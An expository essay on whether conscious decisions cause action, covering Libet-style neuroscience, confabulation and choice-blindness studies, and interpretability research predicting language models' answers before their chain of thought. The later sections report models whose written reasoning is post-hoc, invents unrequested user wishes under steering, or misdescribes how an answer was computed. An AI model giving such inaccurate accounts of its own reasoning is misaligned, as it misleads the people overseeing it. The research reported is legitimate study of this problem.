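Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back and side of the brain, made patients strongly intend and want to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left made them intend to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, the patients believed they had made these movements, but the recordings showed no muscle activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, towards the front, the patients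 moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied having moved.

The experience of intending can therefore occur without the movement, and the movement without the experience. Whether people feel that a movement is their own also seems to depend on which part of the brain is stimulated. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, note that patients may recognise movements as their own when the SMA or pre-SMA is stimulated, but may feel that movements come from outside when the primary motor cortex is stimulated. When the neurosurgeon Franck-Emmanuel Roux and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex, they produced many movements but no desire to move.

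The parietal and frontal experiences may also differ in kind, since an urge is not yet an intention. In comments reported by the British Psychological Society, Haggard linked the frontal experience to carrying out movements and the parietal one to predicting what a movement will feel like. If that is right, a strong current in the parietal cortex might produce a prediction so vivid that patients mistake it for the movement.

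These results count against the view that people work out their intentions entirely after they act. Bonicalzi and Haggard observe that the patients reported an intention without any movement from which to infer one.

Felt intentions may still help cause movement, even though patients can have one and not move. A weak current in one small area probably reproduces only part of the activity that normally accompanies an intention. Turning a car's ignition key does nothing when the battery is flat, yet the key is still one of the causes when the car starts normally. The premotor result shows that some movements can occur without a felt intention, but it provides little evidence about whether a person would have reached for a cup without one.

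### Magnetic pulses and the choice of hand

Besides shifting W, magnetic pulses might change the choice itself without the person noticing, and a few experiments have tested this.

In 1990 Ammon and Gandevia had people choose which hand to move when they heard the click of the magnetic coil, and found that the pulse affected their choice. Brasil-Neto and colleagues, including Hallett, found a similar effect in 1992. People more often moved the hand opposite the stimulated side of the brain, mainly when they responded within about 200 ms, and they were not aware of any influence. Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett tried again in 2003 but could not confirm that the pulses biased the choice.

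Even if the bias is real, the pulse may not have changed a decision. A pulse over the right motor cortex might give the left hand a head start, so that it moves first when both hands are almost ready. This would explain why the effect appeared mainly in very fast responses. The participants also had no reason to prefer either hand, so the pulse could affect which one they moved without overriding anything they wanted. It would be more interesting if people could feel they chose freely when something outside them influenced the choice, but the results are too mixed to be good evidence for that.

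### Plans made in advance

Libet studied the last second before a movement, but people often form intentions hours or days ahead. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has studied plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", known as implementation intentions. A person who wants to exercise more might decide, "If it is Monday and I have finished work, I will go to the pool."

In an experiment that Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter published in 1997, students agreed to write a report within two days on how they had spent Christmas Eve. The researchers had half of them also specify when and where they would write it. About three quarters of these students wrote the report in time, compared with about a third of the others. In the same year, Orbell and colleagues reported on women who intended to examine their breasts during the next month. All of those who had planned when and where to do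 it did so, compared with 53% of those who had no such plan.

Meta-analyses usually express such effects as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests in 2006 and found an average *d* of 0.65. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. At the lower figure, the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people were motivated to reach the goal, and when people rehearsed the plan.

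The effect does not always appear in everyday settings. Carrera and colleagues (2018) had members of a private gym choose the days and times when they would exercise over the next two weeks, while a control group recorded when they had exercised in the past two. Among the 877 members, planning did not increase attendance. Choosing times in a calendar may be too loose a plan, and planning may help less with the repeated effort of exercise than with the single report the students had to write. Still, the result is a reason not to expect an effect of 0.65 from every plan.

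The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so a reliable difference in behaviour must come from what they had one group do. Forming a specific plan therefore changes later action, at least in many situations. This agrees with the philosopher Alfred Mele's view, which Triggiani and colleagues adopt, that an intention is an attitude towards a plan, and that the intention's basic function is to get the plan carried out.

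Libet's data do not contradict this. Gollwitzer thinks that a plan makes its cue easier to notice and links the cue to the action, so that the person can respond without deciding again. In 2009 Bayer and colleagues, including Gollwitzer, found that a cue from such a plan could speed up the planned response even when the cue appeared too briefly for people to see consciously. A conscious plan can thus affect an action that later begins without a new conscious decision. Libet's participants, with their distal intention to flex a wrist, may have been in a similar position.

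The planning studies cannot rule out the objection that the brain activity underlying the plan causes the action and the experience of making the plan has no effect. Both groups of students consciously intended to write the report. The researchers varied whether the intention included a time and place, and did not compare a conscious plan with an unconscious one.

A better test would have some people form the same plan unconsciously. If they carried it out as often as the conscious planners, the plan would not need to be conscious to have its effect. But it is hard to see how anyone could form a plan as specific as "after breakfast on Boxing Day, I will write the report at the kitchen table" without consciously understanding it. And if the conscious planners carried it out more often, their brains would also have been in a different state, so a defender of the objection could still attribute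 the whole difference to brain activity.

The planning studies do not support the objection either, because it is compatible with both possible results. It also assumes that the conscious plan is something more than the brain activity, as does the question of whether the man or his brain chose San Diego.

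## Experiments on how people explain their own choices

People can usually say why they chose something, but they sometimes give false explanations that they sincerely believe, which psychologists call confabulation. Confabulation is more directly relevant than Libet's timing data to the claim that conscious decisions are descriptions added afterwards, because some people in these experiments gave reasons that could not have led to their choice. However, the best-known examples involve misleading situations or patients with divided brains, and a large recent study found that people often know quite well how they chose.

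### Reasons for preferring identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

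According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by looking back at the mental process behind it. The knit of a stocking is a more plausible reason for choosing it than its place on a table. Such explanations are often correct. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests is probably right, but a stranger could have guessed the same reason.

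If so, people who were never in the situation should explain a choice as accurately as those who made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five details in the file, including whether the applicant had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such details would affect people's judgements.

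For intelligence, the readers' average reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the details, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three judgements, the readers' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers' guesses were about as accurate. But each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. With so few pairs, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91, so the experiment could not show that the readers lacked insight. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers had some insight.

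In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of people who gave the expected answer (Tide, for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. Almost nobody gave the word pairs as a reason. People instead gave reasons such as that their mother used Tide.

These figures also imply that about half of the people who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, so their explanations may have been true. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that participants may often have been right that something else influenced them more, and that the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

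But even a correct explanation can be a guess. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Slightly less than a third eventually said that his hint had helped. But when Maier gave people a useless hint before the real one, by twirling a weight on a cord, they all credited the useless hint.

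### The split-brain patient and the shovel

The most famous confabulation comes from a patient known as P.S. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons had cut his corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. After this operation, a picture shown briefly on the left of a patient's view reaches only the right hemisphere, and one shown on the right reaches only the left, which usually controls speech.

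In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. When he then picked pictures that went with what he had seen, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and to a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

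The snow scene had not reached the hemisphere that controls speech, so P.S. could not give the real reason for the shovel. He gave a reason that fitted what he could see instead of saying that he didn't know. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, describes a similar case in which the right hemisphere receives the written instruction "walk". The patient gets up and readily gives a reason, although the instruction has not reached the speaking hemisphere.

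Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that fits whatever happens into a coherent story about what the person is doing. Šekrst compares this with language models' unreliable explanations of their own reasoning.

P.S. also correctly said that he chose the chicken because of the claw, and for that choice his speaking hemisphere had the relevant information. The case shows that people may fill a gap in what they know without noticing it, but not that they invent all their explanations. In most people the hemispheres can exchange information, so this particular gap does not arise. P.S. was unusual even among split-brain patients, because his right hemisphere understood a good deal of language.

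### Choice blindness

Healthy people can also explain choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People pointed out only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many explained the choice as if it were their own, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

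The researchers also compared how people explained their real choices and the swapped ones, which they had never made. They found no clear differences in how emotional, specific or certain the explanations were. This may mean that people construct both kinds of explanation on the spot, but it doesn't prove it, because two explanations can sound alike without having the same source.

The basic finding has replicated. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people in Singapore pointed out 16.9% of swapped faces in a computer version. But the detection rate varies greatly with the task. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of the changes to their earlier ratings. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports detection rates for adolescents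 of about 10% at the time, but more than 50% when researchers asked them afterwards.

That last difference suggests that people may notice a swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. The computer swapped eight of each person's choices, and people pointed out 56% of the swaps while explaining their choices. The researchers then told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs again. Participants identified about 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked only 3% of the pairs without a swap. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also been larger after swaps, whether or not they mentioned them.

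Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap. Nine of these said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. Someone who knowingly makes up a reason to go along with an experiment is not confabulating.

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, but it is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and they wrongly picked 9% of the other pairs. Some of the correct answers may also have been inferences, because people who know there were swaps can look for pairs in which they now prefer the other picture. Choice blindness is probably real, but less common than the original 13% suggests.

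### Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation

The people in these studies were wrong about what they chose or why. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley argue that people can also be wrong about whether they caused an action, because they infer this too.

Suppose someone looks at a tree on a windless day and thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this keeps happening, they will start to feel that they are moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley think that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs. They have a thought about a movement, the movement follows, and they feel that they willed it. This feeling depends on three conditions:

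- Priority: the thought comes shortly before the action.
- Consistency: the action matches the thought.
- Exclusivity: nothing else seems to have caused the action.

In the strongest form of the theory, the real causes of behaviour are never conscious. Unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action. The thought is only a preview of the action, like the loudspeaker announcement before a train arrives. People mistake the thought for the cause because it reliably comes first and they cannot observe the unconscious processes.

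The main support for the theory is that people can act without feeling that they are acting, and can feel that they are acting when they are not. People using a Ouija board move the pointer without feeling that they do. In experiments by Wegner and Fuller, students tried to answer questions on behalf of a partner by sensing the partner's finger movements. They answered 87% of easy questions correctly and attributed 37% of the influence to the partner, who had not heard any questions. Such mistakes would be hard to explain if people directly perceived their thoughts causing their actions.

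People can also feel responsible for events they did not cause. *Everyday magical powers* (2006) reports that participants were more likely to believe they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the researchers had first led them to think ill of that person. Spectators felt more responsible for a basketball player's success if they had first imagined it.

### The cursor experiment

Wegner and Wheatley wanted to produce a feeling of will by changing only the timing of a thought. Each of 51 students sat opposite a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The two rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse and moved a cursor slowly over a picture of about 50 toys and other objects. Every 30 seconds or so, the student heard music, which was the signal to stop the cursor within a few seconds.

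On most trials the partner let the student choose where to stop. On four trials, the partner heard instructions through headphones to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students then rated the stop on a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

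The ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts. The higher ratings were in the same range as those for stops the students could make freely, which averaged 56. The words did not seem to make students steer towards the objects. On the free trials, they stopped an average of 7.60 cm from an object when they had just heard it named, and 7.83 cm from it when they had heard a word for something not in the picture.

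The statistical evidence is weak. The partner could not always force the stop, so only 27 to 40 students gave usable ratings for each of the four times, and only eight gave them for all four. The test for the predicted rise and fall gives a p-value of about 0.03. The voodoo and basketball studies support the theory with different tasks, but they do not strengthen the evidence for the cursor result.

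Critics also question what the students were wrong about. The students were moving the mouse together with another person, and many were searching for the object they had just heard named. A student who wanted to reach the swan and felt the mouse stop there under their hand could reasonably give a rating near the middle of the scale. That student would have overestimated their share in a joint action, which is a smaller mistake than feeling that they had acted when they had done nothing. Even the lowest rating meant that the student had allowed the stop, so students could not use the scale to report that they had nothing to do with it.

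Even if the feeling of will is always an inference, the inference may usually be correct. Someone who infers rain from a wet street will sometimes be wrong, because a street-cleaning lorry can also wet it, but rain is still a real cause of wet streets. Wegner and Wheatley accept that real and apparent causes probably match some of the time, and that thoughts may have important causal connections to actions. Their experiment is evidence about where the feeling comes from, but the claim that conscious thoughts are only previews needs separate support, and for that they rely partly on Libet.

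The theory also predicts that people have little feeling of will when they carry out a plan they made long before and haven't thought about since. Experiments on if-then plans, however, suggest that such plans affect what people do.

### When people explain their choices accurately

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues measured how well people know their own reasons when nobody is misleading them. They had 723 people each make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine features of each option, such as the size of the home and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much each feature had mattered to them.

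The researchers estimated how much each feature actually mattered to people from their choices. If someone nearly always takes the larger home, whatever else differs, size must matter a great deal to them. The average correlation between reported and estimated importance was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in one with films. About half of the people choosing homes used a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

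People knew less about the rule they had used to combine the features, such as choosing the home that was better on more of them. Between 35% and 47% identified the rule that best fitted their choices, while about 17% would have by guessing.

Morris and colleagues also recruited 421 observers, showed each one another person's choices and paid them for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts no such difference. This test was also harder than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose observers had not seen any of the participants' judgements.

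The people who chose might have had an advantage from knowing their own tastes, even without observing their own thinking. Someone who knows that they hate small homes could infer that size mattered. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, so such inferences are less likely to be the whole explanation.

### What a false explanation shows about a decision

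Suppose the man who chose the party in San Diego says he went because the music would be better, but he would have chosen the other party if he hadn't seen a poster of the city's beach that morning. He is wrong about why he chose San Diego, but he still compared the two parties, chose one and bought a ticket because of that choice. People can be wrong about what influenced a decision and still be right that they made it.

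The same is true of the stocking shoppers. Each of them examined the stockings and picked a pair. The pair on the right may have seemed softer to them, in which case "it felt softer" correctly reports the impression that led to the choice. They did not know that the pair's position had affected that impression.

Someone who thinks decisions are post-hoc descriptions can reply that false explanations feel just like true ones. If the man would be equally sure of a false reason, his certainty is poor evidence that the reason he gives led him to act. This reply weakens a common argument for conscious control, that people know why they acted, but it does not show that conscious reasons have no effect.

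Even an accurate explanation can come too late to affect the choice it describes, though it may affect the next one. The people choosing homes, for example, reported their reasons after making 100 choices. In the Singapore experiment, people came to like a face more if they had been led to believe they had chosen it, but the effect lasted only minutes, not days or weeks. The change may have come from the false information, from explaining the choice, or from both.

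### How many ordinary choices the evidence covers

These studies don't show what percentage of everyday explanations are false, because none of them took a representative sample of everyday choices. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results would probably overstate the usual error rate.

The evidence for confabulation comes mostly from quick, low-stakes choices between similar options. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps, and others in which people were more likely to notice changes to opinions they held strongly. But in the study of adolescents, detection rates were about the same whether or not the material was relevant to them.

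The evidence for accuracy covers choices in which people compare listed features, as they might when booking a holiday flat online. Morris and colleagues point out that most real choices are not laid out in tables, and that an influence may be harder to notice when nobody has named it. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People may be less accurate or less honest about social choices, where they may not want to admit a prejudice. We can learn little from either body of evidence about decisions such as whether to marry or change careers.

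A random sample of everyday choices would not be enough to show how often people explain their choices correctly, because usually nobody has an independent record of the real reasons for a choice such as taking a job. In the laboratory, researchers can check an explanation because they moved the stockings or varied the homes themselves.

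## Experiments on when language models settle on an answer

Researchers can record every step of the computation behind a language model's answer. Several groups have used these recordings to predict the answer before the model writes any reasoning. The predictions are very accurate for easy questions and simple choices of action. On harder problems, the reasoning often changes the answer.

### How a model writes an answer

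A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It converts the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations, processes them through many layers of calculation, and gives every possible next token a score. A program then picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one, with odds that depend on the scores. It adds this token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer.

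Researchers can read all of a model's activations exactly, whereas brain recordings cover a small sample of neurons or blur the activity of many together. Researchers can also return a model to an earlier state, change some of its activations and see what it writes instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, add that the legal and moral protections against inspecting people's thoughts at will do not prevent researchers from inspecting a model. But researchers still need decoders to interpret the activations.

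### Predicting a choice before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two models that write reasoning before they answer, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of software tools, such as a weather service, and either called a tool or replied without one. The researchers recorded each model's activations just before the first token of reasoning and trained a decoder on them to predict whether the model would call a tool.

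They measured the decoder's success by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a tool call than to a randomly chosen case without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across two models and two sets of test requests, all four results were above 0.9, and three were above 0.95.

The decoder did worse on activations from about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. Its prediction from before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the model's leaning changed or the first prediction had been wrong.

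These predictions are much better than those from brain scans, but less surprising. If someone asks about the weather in Quintana Roo and the list of tools includes a weather service, anyone could guess that the model will use it. Some requests came with no tools. The decoder may therefore have detected how well the tools fitted the request, which is a cause of the choice, rather than the choice itself. The fMRI studies faced a similar problem with people's previous choices.

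The decoder also cannot explain why a model might call a tool in one run and not in another on the same request. Before the reasoning starts, the activations depend only on the request, so they are the same in both runs. Any difference must come from the random selection of tokens as the model writes.

### Changing the signal

To test whether the early signal affects the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations that came before tool calls and subtracted the average for replies without a tool. In a method called steering, researchers add a multiple of this difference to a model's activations, which should push it towards using a tool, or subtract it, which should push it away.

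At the strongest setting, pushing towards a tool changed between 21% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the test, and pushing away changed between 11% and 58%. Steering with a signal of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model.

In one example, the user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B correctly replied that it could not play the song. With steering, it again noted that the request was about playing music, not volume. But it then reasoned that the user might be asking for the volume tool, since that was available, and set the volume to 100.

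Two other language models, acting as judges, compared the reasoning with and without steering and sorted the differences into six categories. Across both steered models and both tests, the judges agreed on the category for 161 choices that steering had changed to a tool call. In 108 of these, the new reasoning contained invented support, such as a made-up detail or a wish the user had not expressed. In another 48, as in the Baby Shark example, it contained a weak argument for dismissing an obstacle.

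Steering away from tools had a different effect. Of the 88 changed choices on which the judges agreed, only four involved invented support. More often the reasoning wavered, became much longer or argued smoothly for the other action. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally made the search at once. With steering, it wrote almost three times as much, raised doubts about whether the city needed a state after it, and asked for more information. The difference makes sense, because calling a tool without the right information means inventing what is missing, while a doubt is enough to justify not calling it. The judges knew which response came from the steered model, which could have influenced their classifications.

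The researchers steered the models throughout the writing, not just beforehand, so the experiment does not show that changing the early state is enough to change the choice. The reasoning may also have helped to bring about the choice, rather than merely justifying one that the steering had already determined. Qwen3-4B can answer without reasoning, and the strongest steering had less effect when it did. On one of the tests, steering towards using a tool changed 29% of choices without reasoning and 62% with it. This difference would be hard to explain if the written reasoning had no influence on the choice, although longer texts also give the steering more tokens to act on.

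### Questions that need the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models without special training in reasoning on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained decoders on the models' activations at the last token before the reasoning. The table gives averages for the five models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Question | AUROC before the reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning, in percentage points |
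|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 9.4 |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | 0.748 | 9.7 |

In general, the decoders did best where reasoning helped least. This would be expected if a model can answer the easy questions from what it has learned but has to work out some of the logic problems while reasoning. Gemma 2 9B, for example, answered 65.4% of the logic questions correctly without reasoning and 89.6% with it.

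Cox and colleagues also altered the reasoning in cases where the models had answered correctly. When they replaced it with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms, which the decoders had predicted almost perfectly, changed in every model. So a leaning can be easy to detect and enough to produce an answer without reasoning, yet a bad argument can still reverse it.

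Steering also changed many answers, in two ways. In one example, the model normally rejected the statement that the footballer Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. With steering, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the statement. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer did not follow from it. Cox and colleagues take these cases as a sign that the signal can affect the answer without going through the reasoning. They acknowledge that steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have favoured one answer at the last moment. They had little success changing answers this way in a model specially trained in reasoning.

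In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's answer changed during its reasoning, without using a decoder. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average.

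The average combines tasks with very different results. The middle column of the table includes brief changes, and the last column counts only those that lasted for several sentences.

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer changed at some point | Answer changed lastingly |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% |
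| Numerical problems | 80.6% | 76.5% |

The paper's title describes the choice of a tool well, but on numerical problems the model usually reached a different answer from the one it would have given at the start. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at some point in about 90% of these problems.

Later reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged may do more than explain it. Someone who checks a restaurant bill and gets the same total could have found a mistake. Datta and colleagues can identify the last change of answer only because they know how the reasoning ended. But they found that stopping Qwen3-4B early, when a decoder indicated that the answer would not change, saved 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. So much of the later reasoning was unnecessary for getting the answer right, though it could still have mattered in the few cases where stopping early did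 harm.

Larger models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in the reasoning, they compared a decoder's prediction of the final answer with the judgement of another language model that could read only the text so far. If the decoder can identify the answer long before a reader can, the written reasoning does not show how far the model has already settled on it.

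On general-knowledge questions, the decoder was far more accurate than the reader from the start. On graduate-level science questions, both began close to chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in how the two improved over the course of the reasoning was 0.417 on the easier questions and only 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

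Passages in which a model backtracked or had a sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the decoder's prediction also shifted a lot, which suggests that they are not just a style of writing. But Boppana and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the passages and the shifts happened at the same time.

They also compared models of different sizes on the easier questions. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the decoder's accuracy was close to chance at the start, while in the largest it was high almost immediately. One model may need reasoning to answer a question that another can answer without it. Results from the small models in the other studies may therefore not apply to the most capable models, which can probably answer many more questions without reasoning.

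Asking a model for reasons can also affect choices that have no single correct answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examines how models choose between risky options. Most models chose more like an idealised rational agent when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a full mathematical explanation often had less of this effect. Several reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made much the same choices either way. The request is part of the text the model processes, so it could have changed the choices even without the explanation.

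### Asking about a choice that never took place

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether a model's later report of a choice shows that it had made one. Shkolnikov showed the models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which option they had chosen.

Both models named an option, and their answers were spread across all ten. But the text up to the word "DONE" was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state at that point every time and could not have settled on option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. The difference arose only after the question, when the program selected the tokens of the answer.

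To test whether the models could remember a secret, Shkolnikov put a choice into the text with the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8". The models gave about 99.9% of the probability to that option. When they had to name the item behind the number instead, they were right in all 160 cases. Once a choice they had made themselves was in the text, they stuck to it in about 99% of cases.

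The models' explanations followed the same pattern. When the text already contained a choice but no reason for it, the models gave reasons anyway. When Shkolnikov had supplied both a choice and a reason, they reported that reason.

This demonstrates an invented choice more clearly than any experiment on people can. In choice blindness experiments, people really had chosen a photograph, and researchers then misled them about which one. Nobody can return a person to the same brain state and ask again to see whether the answer changes. The result applies only to choices that leave no trace in the text. A model that wrote its choice in a hidden chain of thought before replying "DONE" would have an actual choice to report.

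### Comparisons with Libet and the interpreter

In a comparison with Libet's experiment, the early signals in the activations before the reasoning would correspond to the readiness potential (RP), and the written reasoning to a conscious decision that comes too late to matter. Esakkiraja and colleagues ask a question much like Libet's, whether a model decides before or after it thinks.

Barez and colleagues compare a model's written reasoning with the interpreter that Gazzaniga proposed to explain the behaviour of split-brain patients. They suggest that a model may do many calculations in parallel and then write a single orderly story about them. They describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its activations showed that it worked partly from stored approximations, such as the rough sum of a number near 36 and one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described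 the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues call their comparison speculative and warn against treating models as if they had human minds.

Šekrst extends the comparison to theories on which a conscious self is partly a story the brain tells about itself. She argues that a correct explanation can also be such a story. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activations pass through a representation of Texas on the way to "Austin". A written explanation that mentions Texas would be accurate, but the model need not have consulted its activations to write it. It could have learned from its training data how people usually explain such answers. Nisbett and Wilson made the same point about people who correctly explain why they enjoyed a party.

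The comparison with the interpreter fits best when a model explains an answer it has already given, as in the addition example. Even then, there is no equivalent of the cut between the hemispheres, because the model still has access to activations from the earlier text while it writes its explanation. It is unclear whether it uses them to describe its own processing. Šekrst cites experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Some models could sometimes name the concept, but they also reported concepts nobody had inserted.

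A more serious problem with the comparison to Libet is that the experiments on models have no equivalent of W, the reported time of the urge. Researchers can find when a decoder first predicts the answer and when the written reasoning first indicates it, but neither is a report of when the model became aware of choosing. Asking the model would not help much, because the secret-choice experiment shows that a model may report a choice it had not made until it was asked. Researchers also do not know whether models are aware of anything.

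A model's written reasoning also differs from the reports in Libet's experiments because it comes before the answer. Libet's students reported W after they had moved, so the report could not affect the movement. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input from which it calculates the next, much as a person doing long multiplication on paper works from the figures already written. When Cox and colleagues inserted a mistake into the reasoning, many answers changed, which indicates that the reasoning can affect the answer.

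However, writing before answering can help a model even when the text means nothing. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models that first produced meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, solved problems they had previously failed. The extra tokens let the models do more computation. A rise in accuracy therefore shows only that something useful happens while the model writes. Showing that the words matter requires changing them, as in the experiments with inserted mistakes.

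Finally, as with the fMRI predictions, predicting a model's answer early does not show that the answer is already fixed. A more direct test would be to change the early activations and then let the model reason and answer without further intervention. Researchers could then repeat the test while keeping the original reasoning in place. If the answer still changed, the early activations would be affecting it by another route. If it changed only when the reasoning did, the reasoning would be part of how the model reaches its answer.

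## Arguments about whether there is a separate decider

John Eccles believed that the conscious will acts on the brain from outside, and Libet came to hold a related view. Few neuroscientists now accept a separate decider of this kind. Some still conclude from Libet's results that the brain, rather than the person, makes decisions, but this follows only if a person is something apart from the brain's activity.

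### A mind that acts on the brain

Eccles (1982), in *The Initiation of Voluntary Movements by the Supplementary Motor Area*, proposed that the decider acts on the brain through the supplementary motor area (SMA). In his account, a non-physical intention sets off activity in the SMA, and all voluntary movements begin with this activity. The SMA then calls up programs for learned movements from other areas, such as the cerebellum at the back of the brain. Eccles thought that intentions activate the right neurons because people have been learning to make the movements they want since babyhood.

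Eccles based his argument for a non-physical cause on measurements of blood flow. When people rehearsed a complicated sequence of finger movements in their heads, blood flow rose over the supplementary motor area (SMA) but did not rise significantly in any other region measured. He argued that if another part of the brain had activated the SMA, blood flow should have risen in that part too, so the intention itself must have activated the SMA.

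However, Eccles listed the method's limits. Each measurement took a minute, and the detectors missed much of the inner surface of the hemispheres and deep structures such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia. Any of these could have activated the supplementary motor area (SMA). The rehearsal results came from only three people for the left hemisphere and five for the right. A later study by Soon and colleagues found activity in the frontopolar cortex and precuneus that carried information about a choice several seconds before people reported making it. Such choices therefore probably do not begin in the SMA.

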